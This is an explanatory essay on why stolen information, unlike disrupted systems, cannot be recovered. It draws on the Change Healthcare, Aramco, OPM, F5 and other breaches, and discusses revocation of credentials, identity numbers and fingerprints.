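# Stolen secrets and leaked AI model weights as unrecoverable losses

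## What is lost when information is copied?

Information theft is the unauthorised copying of information out of its owner's control. Unlike most other theft, it leaves the owner with the original. The owner loses exclusivity, the condition in which only the owner and those the owner has chosen hold the information. Computer security specialists distinguish this loss from disruption, in which an attacker stops, damages, locks or erases systems or data so that the owner cannot use them. Engineers can usually repair a disrupted system, given time and money, but they cannot make a stranger give up a file, so people often call stolen secrets unrecoverable. Lost exclusivity is unrecoverable in nearly every case, but the word fits the harm that follows less well, because that harm depends on what the thief took, how long it stays useful and what the owner does next.

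### Change Healthcare, 2024

A ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 caused both kinds of loss. Change Healthcare is an American clearinghouse, a company that passes claims and payments between doctors, pharmacies and insurers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned* reports that it handles 15 billion medical claims a year, nearly 40 per cent of all claims. UnitedHealth Group, a large health insurer, bought it in late 2022.

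Witty (2024), then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told senators in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* that on 12 February criminals used compromised credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove who is asking for access) to enter a remote-access portal. The portal did not require a second proof of identity. The intruders moved through the network, copied data and, on 21 February, encrypted the company's systems. The company later dated the copying to 17–20 February in written answers to the Senate Finance Committee (*Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*). A criminal group known as ALPHV or BlackCat claimed responsibility for the attack.

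UnitedHealth cut Change off from other networks the same day, and claims stopped flowing. Pharmacies recovered fastest, and by 7 March 99 per cent of those connected before the attack could process claims again. According to Witty, Change's payment processing was at about 86 per cent of its earlier level on 1 May. The clearinghouse did not return until November, nine months after the attack, and KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024) noted that work on other platforms was continuing. UnitedHealth Group's web page, *Information on the Change Healthcare Cyber Response*, now describes the services as restored.

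In an American Hospital Association survey cited in Government Technology's *9 Months After Breach Change Healthcare Billing Back Online*, 94 per cent of hospitals reported a financial impact from the outage. UnitedHealth lent $8.5 billion to doctors and hospitals whose income had stopped, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare restores claims clearinghouse*. Healthcare Dive reported that the attack cost UnitedHealth itself $3.1 billion in 2024, almost double the $1.6 billion it had first expected. Late in 2025 the company set aside another $799 million against provider loans and other customer balances, according to its annual report, *UNH Q4 2025 Form 10-K*.

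The repair was slow and costly, but it ended. Witty told a House committee that the ransomware had reached both the primary and backup systems that were outside the cloud, Healthcare Finance News reported. Backups from before the attack still survived. Engineers loaded them into a newly built environment and replaced thousands of laptops. Before switching on each service, they gave it new keys and passwords and had at least two outside vendors scan it.

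While services were returning towards normal, the reported number of people whose records had been copied kept rising. The records were mostly claims data, such as insurance numbers, diagnosis and treatment codes and payments, and in some cases included names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers. The company found no sign that doctors' charts or full medical histories had been copied. In July 2024 it reported the breach to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) with a placeholder figure of 500 people, the smallest number that puts a breach on the department's public list. According to HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*, about 100 million notices had been sent by October 2024, and the number of people affected was about 190 million as of January 2025 and 192.7 million as of 31 July 2025. That is nearly two-thirds of the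 US population and the largest healthcare data breach on record, according to Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025).

UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin, and Witty told senators that protecting personal health information had guided his handling of the demand. The payment did not end the extortion, partly because the criminals divided the work. SecurityWeek described the usual arrangement: an affiliate breaks in and steals the data, the group's operators supply the software and negotiate, and the affiliate receives about 80 per cent of the money. BlackCat's operators appear to have kept the whole sum, announced that the FBI had raided them, and shut down. On 8 April a new group, RansomHub, claimed to hold four terabytes of the data and threatened to sell it unless it received a further payment, according to a letter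 from the Senate HELP Committee (2024). RansomHub then changed its listing to "for sale". The affiliate said the ransom had bought only a decryption key, according to *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers* (2024).

When asked in the House whether the hackers had kept copies, Witty answered, "I cannot affirmatively say that." No one in his place could have, because a victim can test a decryption key on a locked file within minutes but has no way to test a promise that stolen data was deleted. The limited evidence about such promises is discouraging. Krebs on Security's *BlackCat Ransomware Group Implodes After Apparent $22M Payment by Change Healthcare* (2024) cites an official of Britain's National Crime Agency as saying that LockBit, another large ransomware gang, never deleted victims' data after they paid.

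It is less clear how much harm followed. The company found 22 screenshots, some showing identifiable health information, that stayed on the dark web for about a week. It reported no further publication, though at least one journalist disputed this after saving copies of other leaked pages. The House committee wrote in its summary that a third of Americans had their data "leaked to the dark web", but Witty had only estimated how many people's data the attack involved. Almost a year later, the company still knew of no misuse, according to NetSec.news' *190 Million Healthcare Records Compromised in Change Healthcare Cyberattack*. This is weak reassurance, since a fraudster who opens an account in a patient's name does not reveal where they got the name. Still, it is a reason to distinguish the company's loss of exclusive control over the records, which is certain, from large-scale harm caused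 by the copies, which nobody has publicly shown.

### Saudi Aramco, 2012

A few years later, the effects of an attack that only destroys data look quite different from those of a theft. On 15 August 2012, malware that researchers named Shamoon spread through the office network of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. It overwrote files and then the part of each disk that a computer needs to start, disabling about 30,000 workstations. A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility, and American officials suspected Iran. Oil production ran on separate systems and continued.

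Accounts of how long Aramco took to recover vary with what each speaker counted. Aramco announced on 26 August, eleven days after the attack, that it had restored its main internal network services. Chris Kubecka, a security consultant whom the company hired after the attack, told CNN in 2015 that the full rebuild took about five months and that Aramco bought some 50,000 hard drives for it. By either measure, the disruption ended. The wiping gave the attackers none of Aramco's information to sell or use later, and once the company had replaced the last machine, its remaining losses were money, working time and any files that nobody had backed up.

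### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify such losses as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, all of which US federal law defines. Confidentiality means only authorized people can see the information. Integrity means nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it. Availability means those entitled to use it can do so promptly and reliably. Shamoon destroyed files, a loss of integrity, and left staff without working computers, a loss of availability. The encryption at Change Healthcare was mainly an attack on availability, and the copying in the four days before it was an attack on confidentiality.

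Backups can restore integrity and availability because both depend on what the owner has. If a file is corrupt or locked, a good older copy can replace it. Confidentiality depends on who else has the information. The owner has exclusivity when only people the owner has chosen have the information, and a theft ends it by giving the information to someone else. Restoring from a backup changes what the owner has but does not take the information away from the thief, and each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

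The same asymmetry makes copying hard to notice. A wiped computer is discovered when somebody tries to switch it on, but copying leaves the original in place and unaltered, and computer systems read files all the time. A thief with a valid password looks much like an employee and leaves only faint traces, such as an odd login or an unusual volume of outgoing traffic. At Change Healthcare the copying ran for four days. By the company's account, it detected the intrusion on 21 February, when the criminals encrypted its systems, an obvious sign that would have been missing if they had only copied the records.

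Even then the company did not know whose records the attackers had taken. They had also encrypted its customer database, which made it hard to work out whom to notify, as Government Technology's *Change Healthcare Hack May Touch a Third of Americans* reported. To find out what the attackers had, the company's analysts had to work from a copy of the stolen files that the FBI supplied weeks after the attack.

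The value of a copy to a thief depends on the information. A diagnosis code is a fact about someone, and a password gives access to something else. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so a thief who copies the weights has the working product itself.

### Four meanings of recovery

A company that says it has recovered from an intrusion may mean any of four things, and the claim can be true in one sense but false in the others.

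Recovery most often means restoring the system, which both Aramco and Change Healthcare did. It can also mean revocation, which makes a stolen item useless by changing what it opens or refers to. Change Healthcare replaced keys and passwords across its network, so a login copied in February 2024 should no longer work there. It could not do the same for patients' data, because nobody can give a person a new date of birth or treatment history. How well revocation works varies widely by type of data.

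Some owners can also wait until the stolen item is out of date. A company's unpublished quarterly results are valuable to a thief only until the company publishes them. Other secrets keep their value for much longer if they stay secret. One senator raised the case of children in written questions to Witty. Criminals can use a child's record as a clean identity to open accounts and apply for loans, and it often takes years for anyone to notice.

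Compensation shifts some of the cost of a breach but doesn't recover the information. UnitedHealth offered two years of free credit monitoring and identity-theft protection, with a call centre staffed by clinicians. When the senator asked what it would do over the longer term, particularly for children, the company pointed to the same offer. HIPAA Journal reported that a court had let Nebraska's lawsuit over the breach go ahead. According to Nixon Peabody, federal health regulators had announced no findings or penalties as of November 2025.

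None of these undoes a theft. Only restoring exclusivity would, and that rarely happens. One way is for the police to seize every copy before anyone uses it. After a software engineer copied the records of roughly 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians from the bank Capital One in 2019, the FBI arrested her. The bank later reported that the government believed it had recovered the data and had found no evidence that she had shared it. This is about as good as the outcome gets, but it still depends on the belief that no undiscovered copies exist. It also required that American police could reach the thief and that she had not yet passed the data on.

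The other route is for the thief to get only encrypted data while the owner keeps the key. The thief then has a file but not the information in it, so it is fairer to say that the owner never lost exclusivity. American health privacy rules follow this reasoning. They require notifying patients about breaches of "unsecured" information, which excludes properly encrypted records as long as the key is safe. The protection lasts only while the key stays secret and the cipher stays unbroken, and a thief can keep the file in case either fails.

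### Espionage and attack

Lawyers and strategists distinguish espionage from attack much as security specialists distinguish confidentiality from integrity and availability. Espionage means entering a system to learn what is there, while an attack means entering it to disrupt, damage or destroy. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the view that peacetime spying by states does not in itself break international law, although the method may. For the law of armed conflict, it reserves the word "attack" for operations reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. A state can therefore copy a great deal from a rival without giving it the legal grounds for a forceful response that a destructive operation might. The theft of US government personnel records, which came to light in 2015,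 was espionage in this sense, though few Americans regarded it as minor. National criminal laws, however, generally punish unauthorised access for either purpose.

The two aims also call for different behaviour. A spy does best by staying unnoticed for as long as possible, because a victim who learns of a theft can change passwords and plans. Someone who wipes or encrypts a network reveals the intrusion and usually loses access.

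Up to that point, though, theft and sabotage take the same work. Herbert Lin, an American scholar of cyber policy, argued in *Offensive Cyber Operations and the Use of Force* (2010) that spying and attacking both need a weakness in the target, a way to reach it and software to run there, and that they differ only in what the software does. The criminals at Change Healthcare used one stolen login for both. An investigator who found them on 16 February, the day before the copying began, would have seen a valid password and some odd movement between servers, and could not have told from these whether theft, sabotage or both would follow.

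## What did the theft of US personnel records take, and what was restored?

The intruders who entered the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in May 2014 also used a valid login, but they stole data without damaging anything. OPM is the federal government's human resources agency. At the time it also investigated most people who needed a security clearance, and it kept their files. Between July 2014 and March 2015 the intruders copied those files, then federal employees' personnel records, then millions of fingerprints. The agency went on working as usual. The government has since tightened OPM's security and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on services for the people in the files, but whoever took the copies presumably still has them.

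### How the intruders got in

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) begins in July 2012, the date of the earliest access that investigators could infer from malware they found three years later. They know little about what happened next because OPM logged too little of its network traffic. A committee staffer quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) said the United States would probably never know what the intruders touched during a period of about 17 months.

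In March 2014 an outside party told the government that somebody was taking data from OPM. The agency began to log traffic into and out of the system that held the background files, and watched the intruder for two months before acting. According to the committee, the intruder copied documents about that system while OPM watched. A witness told the committee that the documents would have shown an attacker how the systems were laid out, and might have included the names of accounts and machines.

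OPM expelled this intruder on 27 May. It did not know that on 7 May somebody had logged in with a credential belonging to KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor on background investigations, and had planted malware that opened a second way in, which the expulsion did not close. The House Oversight Committee judged in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) that the 2014 and 2015 breaches were probably connected and possibly coordinated. According to the official timeline behind FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), how the thieves obtained the credential is unknown. Once they had it they needed little else, because 99 per cent of people logging in to OPM's networks used only a password.

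The intruders started copying background files on 3 July 2014 and continued into August. In October they moved to an Interior Department data centre that held OPM's personnel records, and they copied those on 15 December. They took the fingerprints on or around 26 March 2015.

OPM noticed the intrusion on 15 April 2015, when a tool it had installed in December to decrypt network traffic picked up connections to opmsecurity.org. Somebody had registered the site a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's civilian identity. By then 343 days had passed since the login with the contractor's credential, and more than nine months since the copying began.

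Removing the intruders took nine days, if the official date of 24 April is right. A former Homeland Security official told FCW that it is easier to be sure the malware is gone than that the hackers are. Those nine days are this case's closest equivalent to the recovery time after a disruptive attack, but their length did not affect the loss, because the last known copying had finished weeks earlier. OPM told the public about the personnel records on 4 June and about the background files on 9 July, a year after the intruders began taking them.

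The committee's Republican majority called the theft preventable. They found that OPM's leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from the agency's inspector general, and argued that requiring a second proof of identity at login as soon as the leaders learned of the threat in 2014 could have delayed or reduced the theft. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat, refused to support the report because he thought it played down the role of contractors and the weakness of the security rules that applied to them. The two complaints are broadly compatible, since the stolen credential belonged to a contractor and OPM's network accepted a password alone.

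Encrypting the files would probably not have protected them. Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, told Congress that an intruder with a real user's credentials can read encrypted data just as that user can.

### Who did it

American officials have blamed China, mostly without publishing their evidence. In June 2015 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said that one had to "kind of salute the Chinese" and that the United States would have done the same given the chance. The House committee's report linked the breaches to two hacking groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, which the security companies Novetta and CrowdStrike had tied to China. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, would say only that the attack came from overseas. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr attributed the OPM theft to China when he announced charges against four Chinese military officers over a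 different theft, from the credit bureau Equifax.

China denied responsibility. In December 2015 its state news agency, Xinhua, described the theft as an ordinary crime rather than a state operation.

The closest thing to a prosecution is the case of Yu Pingan, a Chinese national whom the FBI arrested in 2017 and who pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking. Yu had supplied Sakula, uncommon malware that investigators also linked to the OPM theft, but the charges against him concerned attacks on companies. The attribution of the theft to China is widely accepted and probably right, but no court has tested it. It rests on shared tools, the judgement of intelligence officials, and the fact that the files are more useful to a spy service than to a criminal.

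### Standard Form 86

People who need a security clearance fill in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire that then ran to 127 pages. Applicants list where they have lived, studied and worked, and who can confirm it. They give the Social Security number of a spouse or partner, and the names and details of parents, siblings, other relatives and close friends. They report foreign travel and contacts, illegal drug use, mental health treatment, arrests, and debts they have failed to pay. Investigators then interview neighbours, employers and acquaintances, and some of the stolen files include what those people said.

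The government collects this information to find out whether anything in an applicant's life would give a foreign power leverage over them. A foreign intelligence service that reads the file learns the same thing, along with the names of people through whom it might approach the applicant.

OPM says on its *Cybersecurity Resource Center* web page that it has no evidence that the thieves reached the separate systems that hold federal workers' health, payroll and retirement records. Applicants and the people interviewed about them gave investigators the health and financial information in the stolen files. The thieves also took the usernames and passwords that applicants had used to fill in the form online.

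### How many people

Reports of the theft use several totals, which count different groups. OPM defines them as follows.

| Figure | Whom it counts |
|---|---|
| 21.5 million | People whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen background files: 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and partners |
| 4.2 million | Current and former federal employees in the stolen personnel records |
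| 3.6 million | People in both sets |
| 22.1 million | People in either set: the 21.5 million plus about 600,000 who were only in the personnel records |
| 5.6 million | People in the background files whose fingerprints the thieves also took |

OPM first put the number of stolen fingerprints at 1.1 million, then raised it in September 2015 after a review with the Defense Department, as Biometric Update reported. A letter to OPM from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025) still includes the old figure.

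The totals leave out the relatives, friends and referees whom applicants named without giving a Social Security number. OPM sent these people no letters and offered them no free services, on the grounds that their names and addresses are often public. That is reasonable for fraud, but an intelligence service can use the records to learn who is the sister or old room-mate of somebody with a clearance, which public directories don't show.

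### Repairs, passwords and letters

OPM repaired its own systems, but too late to protect the files already copied. It required two forms of identification at login, hired new security managers and put one official in charge of controlling access to sensitive information. The government later moved background investigations from OPM to the Defense Department.

Passwords were the only stolen item that their owners could easily make useless, and OPM urged applicants to change any they had reused elsewhere. OPM was slower to change its own passwords, and congressional auditors found in November 2018 that it had still not reset some from before the breach.

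Social Security numbers were harder to replace. According to Warner's letter, it was not feasible to issue new ones to millions of people. The government can do so on a small scale. It reportedly gave new numbers to some of the several hundred people whose numbers officials published in the Kennedy assassination files in March 2025. No one can replace a person's fingerprints or change who their relatives are.

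OPM sent people letters saying that their data had been stolen, which at least allowed them to watch for trouble. About a tenth of the letters about the background files came back undelivered, and OPM sent some of them again in the summer of 2016. Each letter contained a 25-digit code for claiming services, so OPM did not have to give the company providing those services another copy of the personal data.

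### Credit monitoring, insurance and the settlement

The most expensive remedy was identity protection for all 22.1 million people, which included monitoring of credit reports and other databases, help repairing a stolen identity, and insurance. OPM first offered 18 months of cover to people in the personnel records and three years to those in the background files, with $1 million of insurance. Congress then required at least ten years of cover and $5 million of insurance, and later extended the programme to the end of September 2026.

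OPM signed two contracts for identity protection services with a company now called IDX, one worth $340 million and the other up to $416 million, according to Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds*. Together they are worth as much as $756 million, though the final bill may be lower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that OPM had committed about $421 million by November 2018 and paid $361 million of it.

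GAO's *Data Breaches* (2019) reports that only 13 per cent of those eligible, close to 3 million people, had used the services by September 2018. The money committed came to roughly $140 for each user. The company had resolved about 27,000 identity repair cases. The insurance covered everyone on the list, whether or not they had signed up, but in three years it paid only 61 claims, worth $112,000 altogether.

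The payout was low partly because identity-theft insurance covers the costs of clearing one's name and generally excludes the money that a fraudster steals, as GAO's *Identity Theft Services* (2017) explains. Claims rarely exceed a few thousand dollars, so GAO thought a $5 million limit was likely unnecessary and might mislead people about how much protection they had. OPM told GAO that raising the limit from $1 million had cost nothing extra, which suggests that the insurers did not expect to pay the higher amount.

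Credit monitoring alerts people after somebody has opened an account in their name, and it does nothing about misuse of a credit card they already have, which is much more common. A credit freeze can prevent new accounts because it stops lenders from seeing a person's credit report, and it has been free for American consumers since September 2018. GAO found no study showing that people with paid services suffered less identity theft, or noticed fraud sooner, than people who checked their own accounts. It also found that OPM had provided duplicate services to the 3.6 million people in both sets of records.

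Federal workers sued OPM and KeyPoint over the breach, and in 2022 the parties settled for $63 million. The settlement offered between $700 and $10,000 to people who could show that the breach had cost them money. When a judge closed the case in 2024, just over 5,000 people had received a total of $4.8 million, and the other $58.2 million went back to the Treasury.

More than 5,000 people may have lost money, despite the small payout. Claimants had to document a loss and connect it with this breach, which victims of fraud can seldom do. The settlement was meant to compensate financial loss, but claimants could prove very little of it.

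### Intelligence officers

The main fear in 2015 was espionage. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the National Security Agency, called the files "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service", in testimony that Inverse reported. He said the theft was a serious blow to American human intelligence but would not end it. A foreign service could search the files for people with clearances who had debts, drug problems or family abroad, and approach them. It could compare fingerprints with those of a traveller using another name. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life* that it could also combine the files with other stolen databases. A junior employee's records could become more valuable if that person later moved into sensitive work, so the files could stay useful for decades.

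The CIA ran its own background checks, so many of its officers were not in OPM's files, and their absence may have exposed them. Officers who work abroad under cover often pose as diplomats, and real diplomats were in the files. A foreign intelligence service could compare a list of embassy staff with the files and look for missing names. In September 2015 the Washington Post reported, citing current and former officials, that the CIA had withdrawn a number of officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution against this.

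Withdrawing the officers was the only publicly reported remedy that dealt directly with the espionage risk, and it limited the harm without restoring anything. Although it may have kept them out of danger, it also removed them from the place where they were useful, and it could not make them anonymous again.

Everyone else got advice as protection against recruitment. OPM's page directed readers to the website of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. GAO wrote in 2019 that identity-theft services do not prevent or directly address non-financial harm, and it listed state espionage among the harms that can follow a breach. Under White House guidance from 2017, an agency may decline to offer the services if none would reduce the particular risk, but by then Congress had required OPM to offer them to victims of its breach.

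There was a case for some financial cover, because in the summer of 2015 nobody outside the group that held the files could be sure it would keep them to itself, and a fraudster can use a name, birth date and Social Security number to open an account. The government could also buy credit monitoring for 22 million people at once, whereas no company sells protection against an approach by a foreign spy. A shorter programme with more emphasis on credit freezes would probably have given most of the same benefit. Extending it to ten years made the response larger but did no more to address the harm that officials feared most.

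### Evidence of misuse

Only one fraud case has been publicly linked to the OPM data, and the Justice Department later backed away from that claim. In June 2018 federal prosecutors in Virginia announced guilty pleas in a scheme to take out personal and car loans from Langley Federal Credit Union with stolen identities, which they initially said came from the OPM breach. Victims of the loan fraud had also been victims of the OPM theft, but the department had not established where the fraudsters got the data. It acknowledged that the victims had other things in common that could explain how their identities were stolen.

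With so many people in the files, such overlaps prove little. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 26 million Americans, about a tenth of those aged 16 or over, were victims of identity theft in the year before its 2016 survey. At the same rate, about two million of the people in OPM's files would have been victims that year even if the thieves had never used the records. The insurance claims do not measure misuse of the records either, because the policy covered identity theft from any source. The OPM records are not known to have appeared for sale, which fits the view that an intelligence service took them.

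The evidence that the stolen records were used for espionage comes from unnamed officials. In August 2015 the Los Angeles Times reported that China and Russia were cross-checking hacked American databases, including clearance applications, to identify intelligence officers. Two officials told the newspaper that this had compromised a network of engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover operatives. In December 2020 Foreign Policy reported that, from about 2013, Chinese intelligence had quickly identified undercover CIA officers arriving in Africa and Europe. American officials suspected that China was using stolen data, according to the magazine.

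The second report is hard to link to the OPM files. The earliest known copying of background files was in July 2014, so it cannot explain identifications made in 2013 unless the intruders also took files in the months for which OPM kept no logs. The first report fits the dates, but it implicates several databases together and gives no detail that an outsider could check. Neither report establishes that a particular officer was harmed because of OPM's files.

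A government that discovered espionage using the OPM files would have good reason to keep it secret, and so would the intelligence service responsible. Fraud is more likely to become public, because victims complain and prosecutors publish charges. The lack of public proof is therefore weaker evidence against espionage than against fraud. Large-scale fraud using the files probably did not happen. An intelligence service has likely used them, given who probably took them, but the scale of that use is unknown.

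### Expiry in 2026

The identity-protection programme was due to end on 30 September 2026. IDX had been telling people that their cover would stop exactly ten years after they enrolled, so those who signed up first reached the end sooner. Government Executive reported that the company's follow-up emails warned "you're unprotected" and offered half-price subscriptions. An OPM spokesperson told the magazine that the agency had considered an extension but rejected it because the programme was expensive and few people had made claims in recent years.

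On 3 August Senator Mark Warner and Delegate Eleanor Holmes Norton introduced the RECOVER PII Act, which would replace the ten-year limit with lifetime coverage for victims. It would keep the $5 million of insurance and let agencies reimburse employees and contractors for services that remove their personal details from the internet. The Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Reducing the Effects of the Cyberattack on OPM Victims Enduring Response* (2026), went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

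Warner argued that once such data is in the wrong hands, "you don't get it back". That is true, and a good reason to expect the risk to outlast any fixed term. But it doesn't show that credit monitoring reduces the risk, so OPM's objection and GAO's earlier findings still apply. The bill also had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. All its sponsors were Democrats, and similar bills had failed before, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers spring to save ID theft services for OPM breach victims*.

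No hearing or vote on the bill was known as of early October 2026, so the programme appears to have ended on schedule. At about the same time, the president signed a narrower law that gives victims of identity theft a single contact at the Social Security Administration, according to FedScoop's *SSA to tighten up service to identity theft victims under new law*. It may help people whose Social Security numbers have been misused, however the numbers were obtained.

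OPM plans to collect detailed health insurance claims on federal workers and their families and keep them for 30 years. Senate Democrats warned that this could expose the workers to another breach (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers again raise alarm over OPM's health records collection plan*). The claims would be more detailed than the health records the thieves found at OPM in 2014.

In late September 2026 the Pentagon confirmed a breach of its own, in which unauthorised users had opened files at the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps records on troops, veterans, civilian staff and their families. The access lasted from October 2025 until 16 July 2026, when the centre found the weakness in a file-sharing system. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Database Breach Exposes Personal Information of More Than 3 Million* (2026), the files covered 2.76 million living people and 294,000 dead. They included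 Social Security numbers and, for some people, military specialities, and the centre had not encrypted them. The Pentagon offered twelve months of credit monitoring, again through IDX. It reported no sign of misuse but had not disclosed who opened the files or whether they made copies, according to Help Net Security's *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people* (2026).

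## Which stolen data can be made useless afterwards?

How much an owner can undo after a theft depends mostly on whether the stolen item gets its value from something the owner, or someone willing to help, still controls. A password is valuable because a computer accepts it, and whoever runs that computer can make it stop. A fingerprint or a medical history remains true of a person no matter who knows it. The thieves who copied OPM's files got both passwords and fingerprints, and the people in the files could change only the passwords.

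### Passwords, keys and tokens

Revoking a credential is simple in principle. When someone logs in, the server checks the credential against its own record. An administrator who deletes or replaces that record makes every copy of the old credential useless, including copies nobody knows about, without having to find the thief.

Tokens, which a service issues at login so that the user doesn't have to retype the password, are slightly harder to make useless. Some services check only a token's digital signature and expiry date, so a stolen token works until it expires, even if its owner changes the password. Engineers limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly, or by ending all of a user's sessions when the password changes.

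Many owners never replace leaked credentials. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for passwords and keys, reported in 2025 that it had found about 23.8 million new ones on the code-sharing site GitHub the year before. It also retested credentials that were working when it found them in 2022, and 70 per cent still worked. A programmer who notices the mistake may delete the line of code but leave the key active, so anyone who has already copied the key can still use it. Only revoking the key makes those copies useless. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and keys forgotten in public code are probably more neglected than keys stolen in a well-known breach, but 70 per cent is high enough to show that many owners don't revoke leaked keys.

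Criminals sometimes use passwords years after they were stolen. In 2024 they used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores business data in the cloud. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, notified about 165 organisations that might have been affected. It traced some of the passwords to malware that had infected computers as early as November 2020. The owners had not changed them, and the accounts did not require a second proof of identity.

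Replacing nearly all stolen credentials may not keep intruders out. In October 2023 intruders breached Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and took credentials belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare replaced all but one token and three service accounts out of thousands, because it wrongly believed those four were unused. Intruders used them the next month to reach its internal documentation and some of its source code. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials.

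Revocation also does nothing about what a thief has already read. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of the company's signing keys to forge tokens and read other people's email. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The forged tokens failed once Microsoft stopped accepting the key, but the hackers still had the emails.

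A thief can begin making full use of a stolen credential within days. Wiz, a cloud security company, followed two stolen keys for AI services in autumn 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Somebody tested each key with a single request about 30 minutes after getting it. One key then received 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that it still worked, until heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Heavy use of the other key began after seven days, with about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. Wiz estimated the combined cost at more than $100,000 at list prices. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, but in both, replacing the key within three days would have avoided nearly all of the cost.

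Security companies call this kind of theft LLMjacking because the thieves run large language models (LLMs) at somebody else's expense. Google's researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

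### Source code and unfixed flaws

A stolen list of software flaws loses its value as people fix the flaws, because the thief can't use a flaw against a machine that has the fix. Patches also weaken stolen hacking tools, since many of them rely on such flaws.

F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of products that governments and large businesses use to direct and protect traffic to their applications. On 15 October 2025, F5 disclosed that hackers working for a state it did not name had kept long-term access to the systems where it develops BIG-IP. The hackers had copied some of the source code, information about flaws that F5 was still working to fix, and details of how a small percentage of customers had set up the products.

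F5 released fixes for 44 flaws at the time of the announcement, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to update the main products within a week. The stolen list then lost value as customers installed the fixes. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, counted more than 266,000 BIG-IP addresses that outsiders could reach, but it could not tell how many already had the fixes.

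F5 had discovered the intrusion on 9 August, so for at least another 67 days the hackers knew about flaws that its customers did not. The US Justice Department had approved a delay in disclosure. One reasonable argument for waiting is that announcing the theft before the fixes are ready alerts other attackers and gives customers nothing to install. But customers who knew of the theft could have taken exposed equipment off the internet or watched it more closely. F5 said that, as far as it knew, none of the flaws on the list was critical or would let an outsider run code remotely, and that it knew of no sign that anyone had exploited them.

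The source code will keep its value for longer. Hackers can search it for flaws that F5 has not found, and fixing one flaw does not fix the others. The stolen copy becomes outdated as F5 changes the product, but F5 can make it useless only by rewriting most of the stolen code. F5 replaced the certificates and keys that it uses to sign its software, and outside reviewers found no evidence that the hackers had altered the code. Only the customers could change the stolen details of their own networks, and some, such as the layout of a data centre, are expensive to change.

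### Identity numbers

Governments could replace stolen identity numbers but seldom do, because so many organisations keep their records under the old ones. The US Social Security Administration gives a new number only in limited circumstances, such as when a victim of identity theft has tried everything else and is still being harmed. It warns that a new number may not solve the problem, because banks and credit bureaus may still hold records under the old one, and that having no credit history under the new number may make it harder to borrow. South Korea has allowed people to change their resident registration numbers since 2017 if a leak has harmed them or might do so, but each applicant has to persuade a committee.

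These numbers are hard to replace because organisations use them both to label a person's records and to check that the person asking is the right one. Estonia uses a personal code, which is not secret, for the labelling, and people prove who they are with a card that holds a cryptographic key and a PIN that unlocks it. In 2017 researchers found a flaw that might have let an attacker work out the keys on about 760,000 Estonian cards. The government suspended the cards' certificates, and cardholders loaded new keys, many of them from home, without having to change their personal codes.

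A government can also change what an identity check requires. In 2022 hackers copied the details of up to 9.8 million customers of Optus, an Australian telephone company, including many driving licence numbers. Several Australian states issued new licences and moved to checks that also require a second number, printed on the card, that changes with each new card. A thief with only the licence number fails these checks. But customers could not replace the birth dates and addresses that the hackers also copied.

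### Fingerprints, medical histories and private conversations

Fingerprints can't be replaced, but the harm from a stolen one depends on how a system uses it. A phone compares the finger on its sensor with a record stored on the phone, and a match unlocks a key, so a thief with a copy of the print also needs the phone. A border agency compares a traveller's fingers with a central database, and anyone who holds a copy of the prints can identify people the same way. This kind of matching is the main worry about the OPM fingerprints, and it will work for as long as the people they belong to are alive.

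A copied fingerprint can also fool a sensor. In 2013, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, used a photograph of a fingerprint to make a false fingertip that unlocked the first iPhone with a fingerprint sensor, within days of the phone's release. Sensors that check for living skin make this harder, and organisations worried about stolen prints can also require a password or card.

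In 2001, researchers at IBM proposed cancelable biometrics, a partial form of revocation in which a system distorts each fingerprint in a repeatable way and stores only the distorted version. If somebody steals the stored version, the operator chooses a new distortion and enrols everyone again. This protects only people whose actual prints the thief doesn't have, because a thief with the actual print can apply the new distortion too.

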